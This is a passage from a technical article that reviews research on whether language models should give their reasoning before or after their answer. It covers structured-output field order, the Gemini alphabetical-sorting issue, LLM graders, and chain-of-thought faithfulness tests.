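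Weaker and older models, such as Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, still solved clearly more problems with examples. Examples with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max generally worked slightly better than the traditional ones, and in a few cases better than no examples.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore examples. In support, they report that replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference, and that Qwen2.5-7B paid little attention to the examples while writing its answers.

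Their count of individual errors suggests otherwise. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B made 183 errors without examples and 182 with eight, but it got only 91 problems wrong both times. Adding the examples corrected 92 errors and introduced 91 new ones. Random sampling can't explain these changes, because the software always picked the most probable token, but even an irrelevant change to the prompt might have had a similar effect.

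Those tests cover only math. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found that adding examples hardly changed which kinds of questions benefited from chain of thought. Examples that show only answers can stop a model from reasoning, which is why they lowered GSM8K scores in Ariel and colleagues' tests.

Examples with explanations can still be useful for classification. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, compared examples with and without explanations on six sets of questions and four models, using examples that the model had previously got wrong. On classification tasks, explanations often raised accuracy, and those written by another language model were competitive with human ones. On math, the results depended on the model and on the source of the explanation. Some of the benefit remained when the researchers attached explanations to examples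 they weren't written for.

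## The order of fields in structured output

Worked examples only suggest an order to a model, but a schema can force one on it. A schema describes the fields that a structured reply must contain. Here is one that puts the reasoning first:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reasoning": { "type": "string" },
    "answer": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["reasoning", "answer"]
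}
```

And here is the answer-first version:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "answer": { "type": "string" },
    "reasoning": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["answer", "reasoning"]
}
```

The model writes the fields one after another, so with the second schema it has to write its answer before any reasoning. A programmer may overlook this difference because software that reads the reply looks up each field by name.

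Companies usually enforce a schema through constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the required format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write this roughly as

p_constrained(next token | text so far) ∝ p(next token | text so far) · 1[token is valid]

where the last factor is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other. After the opening bracket, the answer-first schema permits only the name "answer", followed by a value for it. Even a model that would normally have reasoned first can't do so inside the reply.

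According to OpenAI's current guide, *structured outputs*, replies follow the order of the fields in the schema. In its example, a math tutor solves 8x + 7 = −23 in a list called "steps" and gives the answer, −15/4, in a later field called "final_answer".

OpenAI also has an older JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON but no particular schema, so the model may choose the order of the fields. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that this can hurt performance. On a task that involves joining the last letters of words, GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse in JSON mode than when the prompt merely asked for JSON. All of its replies in JSON mode put "answer" before "reason", so at least part of the apparent harm from the JSON format came from answering first.

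JSON mode helped on some classification tasks, and it considerably improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's performance on a set of medical diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers prevented some errors.

### Gemini's alphabetical fields

Putting the reasoning field first in a schema doesn't help if the provider's software reorders the fields. Around the end of 2024, developers found this happening with Google's Gemini models. In *Output order in structured outputs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer describes using Gemini 1.5 Flash to categorise presentation slides. The schema listed "reasoning" before "primary_categories", but the categories came first. When the developer renamed "reasoning" to "explanation", the explanation came first.

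The software was sorting the fields alphabetically, which put "answer" before "reasoning". Another thread, *Gemini does not respect the order of the properties in a schema*, describes the same concern with "choice" and "rationale". Its author suspected Google's Python library, which stored the fields in a map, a data structure that doesn't preserve their order. Some developers got around the sorting by starting the field names with letters in alphabetical order, as in "a_reasoning" and "b_primary_categories".

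Google had documented this behaviour. yiling's question about a related service, *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*, quotes the documentation as saying that the API "orders properties alphabetically" by default. Google's cloud platform had a setting called propertyOrdering that let developers choose the order of the fields, but Castillo (2024) reports in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* that he couldn't get it to work in the Python library he was using.

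Castillo had noticed the problem because Gemini 1.5 Flash lost at least 10 points on three reasoning tasks when he enforced a schema. He tried 100 randomly generated schemas, and every reply listed its fields in alphabetical order. He then renamed "answer" to "solution", which comes after "reasoning" alphabetically. The large drop disappeared on GSM8K and on a task of joining last letters. On the third task, tracking shuffled objects, the enforced schema still scored 11 points below free text (86.2% against 97.2%), so the sorting can't have been the only cause there.

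The sorting had also affected the study by Tam and colleagues. This table compares their scores for Gemini 1.5 Flash with those Castillo got after renaming the field.

| Task | Study | Free text | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Tam and colleagues | 89.3% | 47.8% |
| GSM8K | Castillo | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Last letters | Tam and colleagues | 65.5% | 0.7% |
| Last letters | Castillo | 82.7% | 81.3% |

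Not all of the improvement comes from the field order. Castillo also improved the prompts, which probably explains why his free-text scores were higher too. He also says that Tam and colleagues left the enforced-schema results out of their analysis because the reversed fields had made replies invalid. Some of the errors may therefore be rejected replies rather than wrong answers.

In November 2025, Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announced that the API now keeps the order of the schema by default for Gemini 2.5 and all later models. The current guide, Google's *Structured outputs*, uses Gemini 3.8 Flash in its examples. In one of them, the model writes its reason for calling a message spam before it picks the type of spam. The guide's list of supported schema properties doesn't include an ordering setting, since one is no longer needed.

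The order of fields is less clear on Google's cloud platform. Google Cloud's *Structured output* still documents propertyOrdering and says in one place that replies follow the order of the schema. Further down, it limits this to the Python library and says that the order is otherwise alphabetical, with required fields before optional ones. Under that rule, a required "verdict" would come before an optional "explanation". Even the page's sample replies for Python follow the alphabetical rule, though they may be left over from an earlier version.

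Function calls are another possible exception. A function call is a structured reply that asks a program to do something, such as search a database, and its fields are called arguments. Castillo couldn't control the order of these arguments in 2024. In *Gemini Function Calling does not respect response schema field ordering*, raghav-malik-bst later reported the same problem with version 1.55.0 of Google's newer Python library. Developers who depend on the order should set it explicitly where they can and check the raw reply, since software that reads fields by name won't reveal a change.

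### Two small tests of field order

The Gemini results compare different prompts and different ways of enforcing JSON. Two developers have published better tests of order, which keep the format the same and swap only the two fields.

In *Structured outputs* (2024), Castillo gave GPT-4o reasoning puzzles from LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new questions. In one, the model has to work out how many pieces result from cutting a triangle along two parallel lines. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the puzzles correctly when the reasoning field came first and 33.3% when the answer field came first.

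Castillo ran each version three times but doesn't say how many questions he used. All the percentages he reports, including the ends of the confidence intervals, are multiples of 1/150, which would fit 50 questions asked three times. The scores would then be 70 and 50 right answers out of 150. The 95% intervals are wide (35.3% to 58.0% and 22.7% to 44.7%) and overlap, but both versions used the same questions, and a test that accounts for this gave a p-value below 0.01.

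Aleksiev's *Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?* tested field order with pictures of paintings. In the easy version, the model had to name the painting's style. In the hard version, it also had to pick a string of random letters whose length was the style's number plus two. Aleksiev doesn't state how many paintings each score is based on.

| Task | Model | Answer first | Reasoning first |
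|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench puzzles (Castillo) | GPT-4o | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Painting style, easy (Aleksiev) | GPT-4.1 | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| | GPT-4.1-mini | 45.6% | 45.2% |
| | GPT-4o | 49.6% | 51.0% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| Painting style, hard (Aleksiev) | GPT-4.1 | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| | GPT-4.1-mini | 3.9% | 10.2% |
| | GPT-4o | 7.0% | 6.8% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 6.1% | 7.9% |

On the easy version, the order changed every model's score by less than 2 points. Both developers tested GPT-4o, so the choice of model can't explain why its score rose 13 points on puzzles and 1 on paintings.

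The difference between the tasks probably explains the different results. Recognising a style relies mostly on perception, with no intermediate result to write down. Cutting up a triangle takes several steps, and Castillo's questions also included an instruction to think step by step before answering. The model could not follow that instruction within the reply when the schema put the answer first, which may have added to the drop in accuracy.

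The hard version does take several steps, so reasoning first should have helped, but it clearly helped only GPT-4.1-mini. The models had named the style correctly about half the time, and their scores still fell to 10% or less, so most of the errors must have come from the later steps. Counting the letters in a random string is difficult for a system that reads tokens, and a short comment in the reasoning field wouldn't necessarily make it easier. Because the scores are so low, we can't learn much about order from this test.

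Neither test is large enough to establish the size of the effect. The order of fields can also matter for diffusion models. In *DConstrain* (2026), the share of correct function calls was 9 points higher for one diffusion model and 44 points higher for another when they could write the fields in any order.

### Losses from the format itself

A model can do worse with JSON than with free text even when the reasoning field comes before the answer. The difference between a free-text reply and an answer-first schema therefore combines the effect of JSON with the effect of field order.

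In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested several kinds of structured output on 100 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini.

| Kind of reply | Accuracy | Typical length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free text with step-by-step reasoning | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode, no fixed schema | 51% | 436 |
| Long schema, described in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

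The 9-point loss in JSON mode could be due to chance (p = 0.12), but the other two losses are far too large for that.

The long schema put reasoning before the answer, so the order of its fields can't explain why accuracy fell by 26 points. It asked for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, an approach and a solution with checks at each step, and apparently only then for the final answer. The length of the instructions explains some of the drop. When Fan asked for the same content in ordinary prose, GPT-4o-mini averaged 53.7% over three runs, compared with 62.3% for a short prompt and 34.3% for the long schema. The format accounts for the gap of about 19 points between the prose version and the long schema.

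The forced function call is closer to an answer-first reply, because the model had to submit its solution immediately, without writing any text first. When it could reason in one turn and call the function in the next, it scored 59%, almost as much as with free text. Most of the harm therefore came from the lack of room to reason, not from the function itself. But 328 tokens is far more than a number needs, so the arguments must have contained other text, and the 10% isn't simply the score for a bare answer.

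Fan also tried schemas of different sizes. When Fan asked GPT-4o for JSON with only an answer field, it got 17.0% of the problems right. With one reasoning field added, it got 58.7%, about as much as without JSON. GPT-4o-mini lost only 5 points with the answer-only schema, and two Claude models lost almost nothing. GPT-4o-mini probably couldn't solve 54% of these problems without working through them. Fan requested the schema in the prompt but didn't enforce it with software, so the model may have reasoned before the JSON began, as many models did when Ariel and colleagues requested a format without enforcing it.

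According to Fan, writing valid JSON and solving a hard problem compete for the same limited capacity, so a model with capacity to spare does no worse when it has to write JSON. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores fit this explanation, at about 89% in every format. But in a later rerun with the long schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original run. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's servers, although Sonnet's other scores stayed the same. If the drop was real, output format can hurt strong models more than the paper suggests.

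Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with the long schema, largely because about half of its replies hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 84.0%.

### When a reasoning field helps

Lee and colleagues compared free text with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX in ten models. They used math problems, graduate-level science questions and ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about working out from clues which person has which attributes. Their structured formats put a reasoning field before the answer field, so the results also measure how much the format hurts performance, not how much answering first does.

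With thinking off and no software enforcing the format, all six open-weight models scored 0.9 to 6.6 points lower on average when the prompt required a format. Three newer commercial models scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher. For the open-weight models, most of the harm came from asking for a format in the prompt. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it without enforcement.

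That finding may not apply to every model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite for Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 25.3 points when software enforced the format. Qwen3-8B lost only 1.2 points. In Lee and colleagues' own tests, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on math when software enforced XML, because it often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

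The results most relevant to field order are those where a required format raised accuracy. Nemotron 3 Nano, a small model from Nvidia, gained 8.4 points on ZebraLogic with JSON. In free text, it tended to start by filling in a table of the solution before it had worked through the clues, and the early mistakes led to others. The JSON format prevented this by making the model reason in a separate field first.

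Olmo 3.1 32B also gained on these puzzles. In 16% of its free-text replies, it guessed without reasoning, and a required reasoning field stopped this. When the researchers excluded the guesses, three of the four gains disappeared or became losses. So the field helped by making the model reason at all, and didn't improve the reasoning of a model that was already doing it.

Neither Fan nor Lee and colleagues tested the same schema with its fields reversed. Their results show why we need tests like Castillo's, where both versions have the performance loss from JSON and only the field order differs.

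### Field order after hidden reasoning

Aleksiev mentions the argument that field order shouldn't matter much for reasoning models, but he tested only models without hidden reasoning. The argument makes sense mechanically, because constrained decoding normally applies only to the visible reply, so the model can use its hidden reasoning whichever field comes first.

Nobody seems to have published a test of a reasoning model on the same schema with the fields in both orders. The closest measurements are of the effect of requiring a format at all. In Lee and colleagues' study, the average effect of a required format on each open-weight model and task ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 3 with thinking off. With thinking on, it ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 8, compared with free-text replies that also used thinking.

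The hidden text also offers some support. The models thought for longer about harder questions, largely regardless of the output format, and at most 3% of the sentences in their thinking mentioned the format. If a model considers the format so little while it works on the problem, swapping two fields is unlikely to change much.

Fan's one result for a stronger model comes from Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from the AIME math competition. Its accuracy was 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON. With extended thinking, JSON accuracy rose to 94.7%, and the gap to free text shrank from 5.3 to 2.3 points. Neither gap is statistically significant.

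Thinking doesn't always help, though. It significantly lowered accuracy in 11 of Lee and colleagues' 72 comparisons, eight of them on ZebraLogic, and it didn't solve the problem for writing tasks. A token limit can also cut the thinking short. *Inference for Reasoning Models* attributes an implausibly low score of 27.2% for Qwen to this.

The order probably still matters in some situations. Developers can turn off or reduce thinking in some models, and a model may think only briefly about a question that looks easy. A schema with dozens of fields may also require small judgements that the model never considered in its hidden reasoning. In these cases, the answer field again comes before the relevant reasoning.

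Researchers can't force the newest flagship models to answer without thinking, but they can easily put the reasoning field before or after the answer field and compare the results. If the argument is right, the difference between the two orders should shrink as the reasoning setting goes up. Until someone measures this, putting the reasoning field first is a reasonable precaution when the reply needs one anyway. If a reasoning model has already worked out the answer, leaving the field out would save time.

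### Showing the conclusion first

Readers often want the conclusion at the top, and structured output makes that easy. The model writes the "reasoning" field and then the "answer" field, and the software displays the answer above the reasoning. The only real drawback is the delay, because an application that shows text as it arrives can't show the answer until the model has finished the reasoning.

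The same approach works for longer documents. A model can write its analysis, then a summary based on it, and the software can move the summary to the top. If the model writes the summary first, it has to predict what the analysis will conclude.

Miranda (2026), in *Two TLDRs Are Better Than One*, describes this problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He had told his agents to end each reply with a one-line summary, but the program's collapsed view hid the end of the reply. If he had moved the summary to the top, the agents would have had to write it before doing the work. He therefore asked for two summaries, a preview called "TLDR-start" and a final one called "TLDR-end". He tells the agents to ignore the first when they write the second, and allows the two to differ, because he expects the model would otherwise copy the first summary to the bottom.

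Miranda didn't measure whether the method works. A wrong preview could influence the analysis and the final summary, like any other wrong first answer. Someone who reads only the top of the reply sees the preview, which is less reliable than the final summary. If software can rearrange the text, writing a single summary last avoids both problems.

Another option is to let the model answer in free text, then use a second call to convert that text into the required format. In Lee and colleagues' tests on open-weight models, this significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with a single formatted reply and lowered it in two. Using two calls roughly doubles the number of tokens and adds a delay. The second call could put the conclusion in the first field with little risk, since it only has to copy what the model concluded in the first call.

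Fan got most of the same benefit within one reply by telling the model to think in free text and then convert the result to JSON. GPT-4o-mini scored 56.7% this way, compared with 37.4% when it had to reason inside the long schema and 59.6% without JSON. This method works only if the interface accepts text before the JSON. If the software enforces the schema from the first token, the reasoning needs its own field.

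## Graders that give the verdict before the explanation

Researchers and companies often use language models to grade text, such as by scoring a chatbot's replies or picking the better of two summaries. A grader usually gives a verdict and an explanation. Some of the best evidence against writing the explanation first comes from grading.

Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) found in *LLM as a Scorer* that the order can change scores a great deal. They sorted dialogues written by a language model into 25 sets, each with at least one problem, such as repetition or contradiction. Four OpenAI models rated every set ten times on a scale from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). These are the mean scores for three of the models.

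| Model | Score only | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

GPT-4-0613 graded much more harshly when it gave its reasons first, although the reasons were similar in both orders. The order barely affected the later version of GPT-4. The prompt contained five special rules, one of which told the model to give more weight to the number of problems than to their impact. When the researchers removed these rules and retested one set of dialogues, most scores fell and the order made less difference. Writing the reasons first may have helped the models apply the rules.

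Chen and colleagues chose not to compare the scores with human ratings, so we know that the order shifted the scores but not whether it made them more accurate.

### Agreement with people

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, did make that comparison. They had ChatGPT rate news summaries and chat replies that people had already rated, and averaged 20 ratings for each text. The table shows Pearson's r, which is 1 if ChatGPT's ratings and the human ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relation.

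| Quality rated | Score only | Score, then explanation | Analysis, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: coherence | 0.344 | 0.557 | 0.635 |
| Summaries: consistency | 0.328 | 0.473 | 0.537 |
| Summaries: fluency | 0.361 | 0.451 | 0.479 |
| Summaries: relevance | 0.353 | 0.509 | 0.444 |
| Replies: naturalness | 0.408 | 0.524 | 0.573 |
| Replies: coherence | 0.443 | 0.477 | 0.486 |
| Replies: engagingness | 0.557 | 0.567 | 0.628 |
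| Replies: groundedness | 0.358 | 0.580 | 0.725 |

Chiang and Lee advise always asking for an explanation, but they didn't find either order significantly better. The analysis-first scores are higher in seven of the eight rows, though, so if anything these results lean towards the usual advice. (The paper also gives a rank correlation, but for the chat replies its values are identical in both orders, which looks like a copying error.)

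Oddly, an explanation helps even when the model writes it after the score. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model that has to justify its score tends to choose one that is easy to justify, and that such a score is more likely to match a person's. If so, software could cut off the reply after the score and keep the benefit.

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) also asked for the score first in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They had hundreds of thousands of short texts to grade from 0 to 2, and started with a prompt from earlier work that asked for the explanation first. With the score first, the grader (OLMo2-32B) agreed more closely with human ratings, and each judgement took about 10 tokens instead of about 150.

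The researchers mention this only in an appendix and give no figures for the explanation-first version, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They also did the human ratings themselves and seem to have used the same ratings to choose the order and to validate the grader, which could make the result look slightly better than it is.

### Training a model on the grades

Graders also help to train other models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested how the order affects this on open-ended questions about medicine and science. Each question came with a list of criteria, and each criterion had a weight. A grader decided whether a reply met each one, and software turned the verdicts into a reward:

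reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

Criteria for undesirable behaviour have negative weights. If a question has two criteria for desirable behaviour, worth 5 and 3 points, and a reply meets only the first, the reward is 5/8. The model in training wrote eight replies to each question, and training made replies like the higher-reward ones more likely.

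The researchers compared verdicts given after a critique, before a critique, and with no critique. They trained two small models (1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters) with two different graders and tested each trained model on two sets of questions per subject, for a total of 16 settings. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the final tests.

Verdict-first grading produced the best model in 12 of the 16 settings, including two ties. This table splits the results by grader. Each score is an average over eight settings, calculated from the published results. The maximum score is 1.

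| Grader used in training | Critique, then verdict | Verdict only | Verdict, then critique | Settings where verdict-first was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.341 | 0.349 | 0.359 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.352 | 0.350 | 0.353 | 4 of 8 |

So the whole advantage of giving the verdict first comes from the weaker grader. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a grader isn't very capable, an inaccurate critique can skew the verdict that follows, which can't happen if the verdict comes first. Ye and Durrett similarly found in 2022 that InstructGPT often got facts wrong in explanations it wrote before answering.

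Anchoring doesn't explain why verdict-first grading also beat asking for the verdict alone, because the grader decided before writing any critique in both cases. The request for a justification may have changed the verdict, as Chiang and Lee suppose, or the difference may be partly noise. Repeated runs of the same setting sometimes differed by 0.02, about as much as the gain from changing the order.

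GPT-OSS-20B may also have reasoned before its visible reply, in which case one would expect the order to matter little.

A grader can help train a better model without grading more accurately. In the same study, training with scores from 0 to 10 usually produced better models than training with yes-or-no verdicts, but the scores weren't consistently more accurate. The researchers therefore also checked the verdicts against the majority vote of three stronger models. Verdict-first grading was the most accurate in five of eight settings.

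Compared with critique-first grading, it recognised more of the criteria that a reply met but also passed more that it didn't meet. Overall accuracy depends on how common each case is:

accuracy = s · (share of met criteria recognised) + (1 − s) · (share of unmet criteria recognised)

where s is the share of criteria that are really met. If the first share rises by 5 points and the second falls by 5, accuracy improves whenever s is above one half. A more lenient grader can therefore look more accurate simply because most criteria in the test are met.

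In seven of eight settings, the critiques also supported the verdicts more often when the verdicts came first. That fits models' tendency to defend their first answers.

The reference labels are another weak point, because three language models voted on them and one of the three, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the final tests. In a check with a 7-billion-parameter model as both student and grader, verdict-first grading did better than critique-first by less than 0.01 in three of four tests and worse by 0.035 in the fourth, so it was slightly worse on average.

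### Longer reasoning and forced verdicts

Small graders can benefit from stronger reasoning than a short critique provides. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters with their thinking mode on and off. The models graded more accurately with thinking on, and using better prompts with thinking off didn't close the gap. A model trained to reason at length may catch some of its own mistakes, which a two-sentence critique leaves no room for.

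Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured graders' consistency, which doesn't require human ratings. The graders compared every pair of answers twice, with the positions swapped, and the researchers counted how often the preference changed. More reasoning improved consistency only slightly. Having the grader write its own criteria for the question reduced inconsistency by 16.1%, so what a grader writes before its verdict may matter more than how much it writes.

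Some evaluation software doesn't let the grader write anything. It compares the probabilities of, say, "A" and "B" as the first token of the reply and takes the more probable letter as the verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* that this can badly distort measurements of position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears.

When free to reply in their own way, three Qwen3 graders began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of answer pairs. When the software took a letter as the verdict anyway, it was mostly the letter of the answer shown first. Across 924 such pairs, swapping the two answers changed which one the grader preferred in 89.7% of cases when the verdict was forced, compared with 47.5% when the grader could finish its reply.

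Yet accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions. Forcing the verdict may therefore have little effect on the quality of the grades, but it makes estimates of the grader's bias very wrong.

### Which tasks gain from written reasoning

Grading for fluency or coherence has few intermediate results to write down, which may be why the order matters less consistently than in arithmetic. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) draws on 110 papers for 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as tracking coin flips, 12.3 on math and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, models averaged 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without.

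In that collection's grading studies, chain of thought did not improve essay scoring, but it helped a lot on one company's private data for evaluating dialogues.

The researchers then tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions and found the same pattern. On MMLU, up to 95% of the total gain from chain of thought came from questions that had an equals sign in the question itself or in the reply. They also separated planning a solution from carrying it out, and found that chain of thought mainly helped with carrying it out, though software built for calculation or logic did this better.

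Ariel and colleagues later showed that many published comparisons let the "direct" answer include reasoning, so the gains from reasoning reported in the literature are probably too low. The 2024 review's own tests included a check that direct answers came early in the reply. But these tests compared reasoning with no reasoning, so they don't show whether an explanation after the answer would have helped.

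### Questions about pictures

Recognising what is in a picture might also need few written steps. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) gave two 7-billion-parameter models the same instructions and changed only whether the explanation or the answer came first in a JSON reply (*Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*).

In one task, a model sees a picture and a sentence and decides whether the picture supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers tested the models as released and again after fine-tuning (further training) on explanations in both orders. Each cell shows the F1 score with the reasoning first, then with the answer first. F1 is high only if a model finds most cases of a label and rarely applies it wrongly.

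| Right label | Qwen-VL, as released | Qwen-VL, fine-tuned | LLaVA, as released | LLaVA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | 81.3 / 81.7 | 83.4 / 87.1 | 63.3 / 67.2 | 80.5 / 83.4 |
| Neither | 55.1 / 54.1 | 71.0 / 73.5 | 14.2 / 11.4 | 67.6 / 72.6 |
| Contradicts | 79.2 / 52.1 | 87.4 / 88.4 | 62.4 / 75.6 | 83.5 / 86.4 |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen-VL was 27 points worse on contradictions when it answered before explaining, while LLaVA was 13 points better. After fine-tuning, both models did better on every label when they answered first, by at most 5 points. Qwen-VL had been given the correct label when it wrote the training explanations for this task, so they may have been better as justifications than as a way to work out the label.

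In another task, a large effect of order can be misleading. Qwen-VL had to choose which of two pictures matched a caption. When the first picture was correct, it was right 71.5% of the time with reasoning first and 42.5% with the answer first. When the second picture was correct, it was right 55.5% of the time with reasoning first and 82.5% with the answer first. The averages are almost equal, at 63.5% and 62.5%. Changing whether the reasoning or the answer came first seems to have changed which picture position the model favored, and hardly affected its ability to match captions to pictures. If the correct picture had always come first, putting the reasoning first would have appeared to raise accuracy by 29 points.

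Reasoning first also caused more formatting errors. Qwen-VL sometimes wrote an explanation and then answered that none of the options was right, or wrote a caption instead of choosing an option. Fine-tuning largely removed these errors.

### Driving and robot arms

Reasoning before each decision also takes time in a self-driving car. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, describes models trained to decide where to drive in underground car parks, for example by following exit signs. One version reasoned before deciding, and another explained its decision afterwards. The researchers also tried both orders with OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm.

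| Task | No reasoning | Reasoning, then action | Action, then explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-park decisions (F1) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 74.5 |
| Robot arm (successful attempts) | 62.0% | 67.1% | 69.2% |

Acting first did best on both tasks. For driving, reasoning first did worse than no reasoning, but that depended on the model. The version with the least prior training in driving improved from 63.7 to 68.9 when it reasoned first. The strongest model's reasoning-first score also rose, from 72.1 to 73.9, when the researchers trained it on shorter explanations that kept only what mattered for the decision.

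The model's written reasoning strongly influenced what the car did. When Lin and colleagues reversed the directions in that reasoning, F1 fell from 72.1 to 16.8. A model that follows its reasoning so closely will also follow any mistakes in it, and Zhang and colleagues suspect the same danger in critiques.

The versions in the table differ in training as well as output order. A model trained on an equal mixture of both orders gives a cleaner comparison, since only the requested order changed. It scored 71.7 with reasoning first and 74.0 with the decision first. However, the driving data are private, and the tasks involve single short decisions, so the results might differ for a long journey that requires planning.

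The researchers also tried both orders on questions about videos, without further training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Video-R1, a model trained to reason about videos, both scored 1 to 4 points higher on all three benchmarks with the answer first.

### Explanations after the label in training

The driving model that explained its decisions afterwards also scored higher than the one that was never trained to explain them (74.5 against 73.5). Each explanation came after the decision and couldn't affect it, so learning to write explanations must have improved the model itself.

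In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) studied this effect in distillation, where a small model learns from the output of a larger one. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote explanations for the right answers to multiple-choice questions about common sense and elementary science. The researchers then trained three small models on the answers alone, or with the explanation before or after the answer. In other versions, they shuffled the words of each explanation.

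The table gives the average accuracy over three sets of questions, calculated from the published scores.

| Training text | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.8% | 67.1% | 66.7% |
| Explanation, then answer | 67.7% | 71.4% | 70.5% |
| Answer, then explanation | 70.7% | 75.5% | 73.2% |
| Shuffled explanation, then answer | 36.4% | 34.5% | 27.2% |
| Answer, then shuffled explanation | 70.1% | 74.2% | 71.6% |

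Explanations helped in either position, but more when they came after the answer. A model trained to answer first and then explain can stop as soon as it has answered, so it needs no more compute to run than one trained on answers alone.

Shuffling the words in the explanations did severe harm when the explanation came first, because the model had to write similar nonsense before it answered. It did almost no harm when the explanation came after the answer. About 15 important words per explanation gave the full benefit, while 15 words that merely resembled the answer gave almost none. Apparently the small models learned which words in a question are connected to which answers, which didn't require coherent reasoning.

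The comparison may understate how well reasoning first works. In one of the printed training examples, the explanation placed before the label begins "The answer is B because bodybuilders typically have more strength than nerds". A model trained on such text learns to give its answer before its reasoning, even when the explanation comes before the label. It is unclear how many of the explanations began this way.

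In addition, a model can often answer these questions without intermediate steps. Wadhwa and colleagues didn't test arithmetic, where such steps matter more.

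## Answers settled before the written reasoning begins

A model can write its reasoning before its answer without using that reasoning to reach the answer. If the answer is already fixed when the model starts to explain, the explanation is post-hoc reasoning, and often nothing in the text shows this.

Researchers have two main ways to detect whether an answer was settled before the written reasoning began. They can change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or they can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the coming answer from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute for each token.

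### Cutting the reasoning short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each piece of reasoning short after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from what was left. In a second test, they replaced one sentence with a version containing a mistake and let the model continue from there.

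The second and third columns show roughly how often the answer differed from the original, averaged over all the places where the researchers made the cut or inserted the mistake.

| Questions | Changed by a cut | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
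| MMLU | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | 11% | 20% | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 7% | 15% | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 5% | 11% | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The better the model did on a task without reasoning, the less its answers depended on the reasoning, with TruthfulQA as the main exception. Removing all of the reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA but less than 10% on the three sets of science questions.

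Reasoning that decides the answer doesn't necessarily improve it. The effect on accuracy is

gain = (share of answers changed from wrong to right) − (share changed from right to wrong)

On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only 1 point, so it must have corrected almost the same number of answers as it made wrong. On HellaSwag, it made more answers wrong than it corrected.

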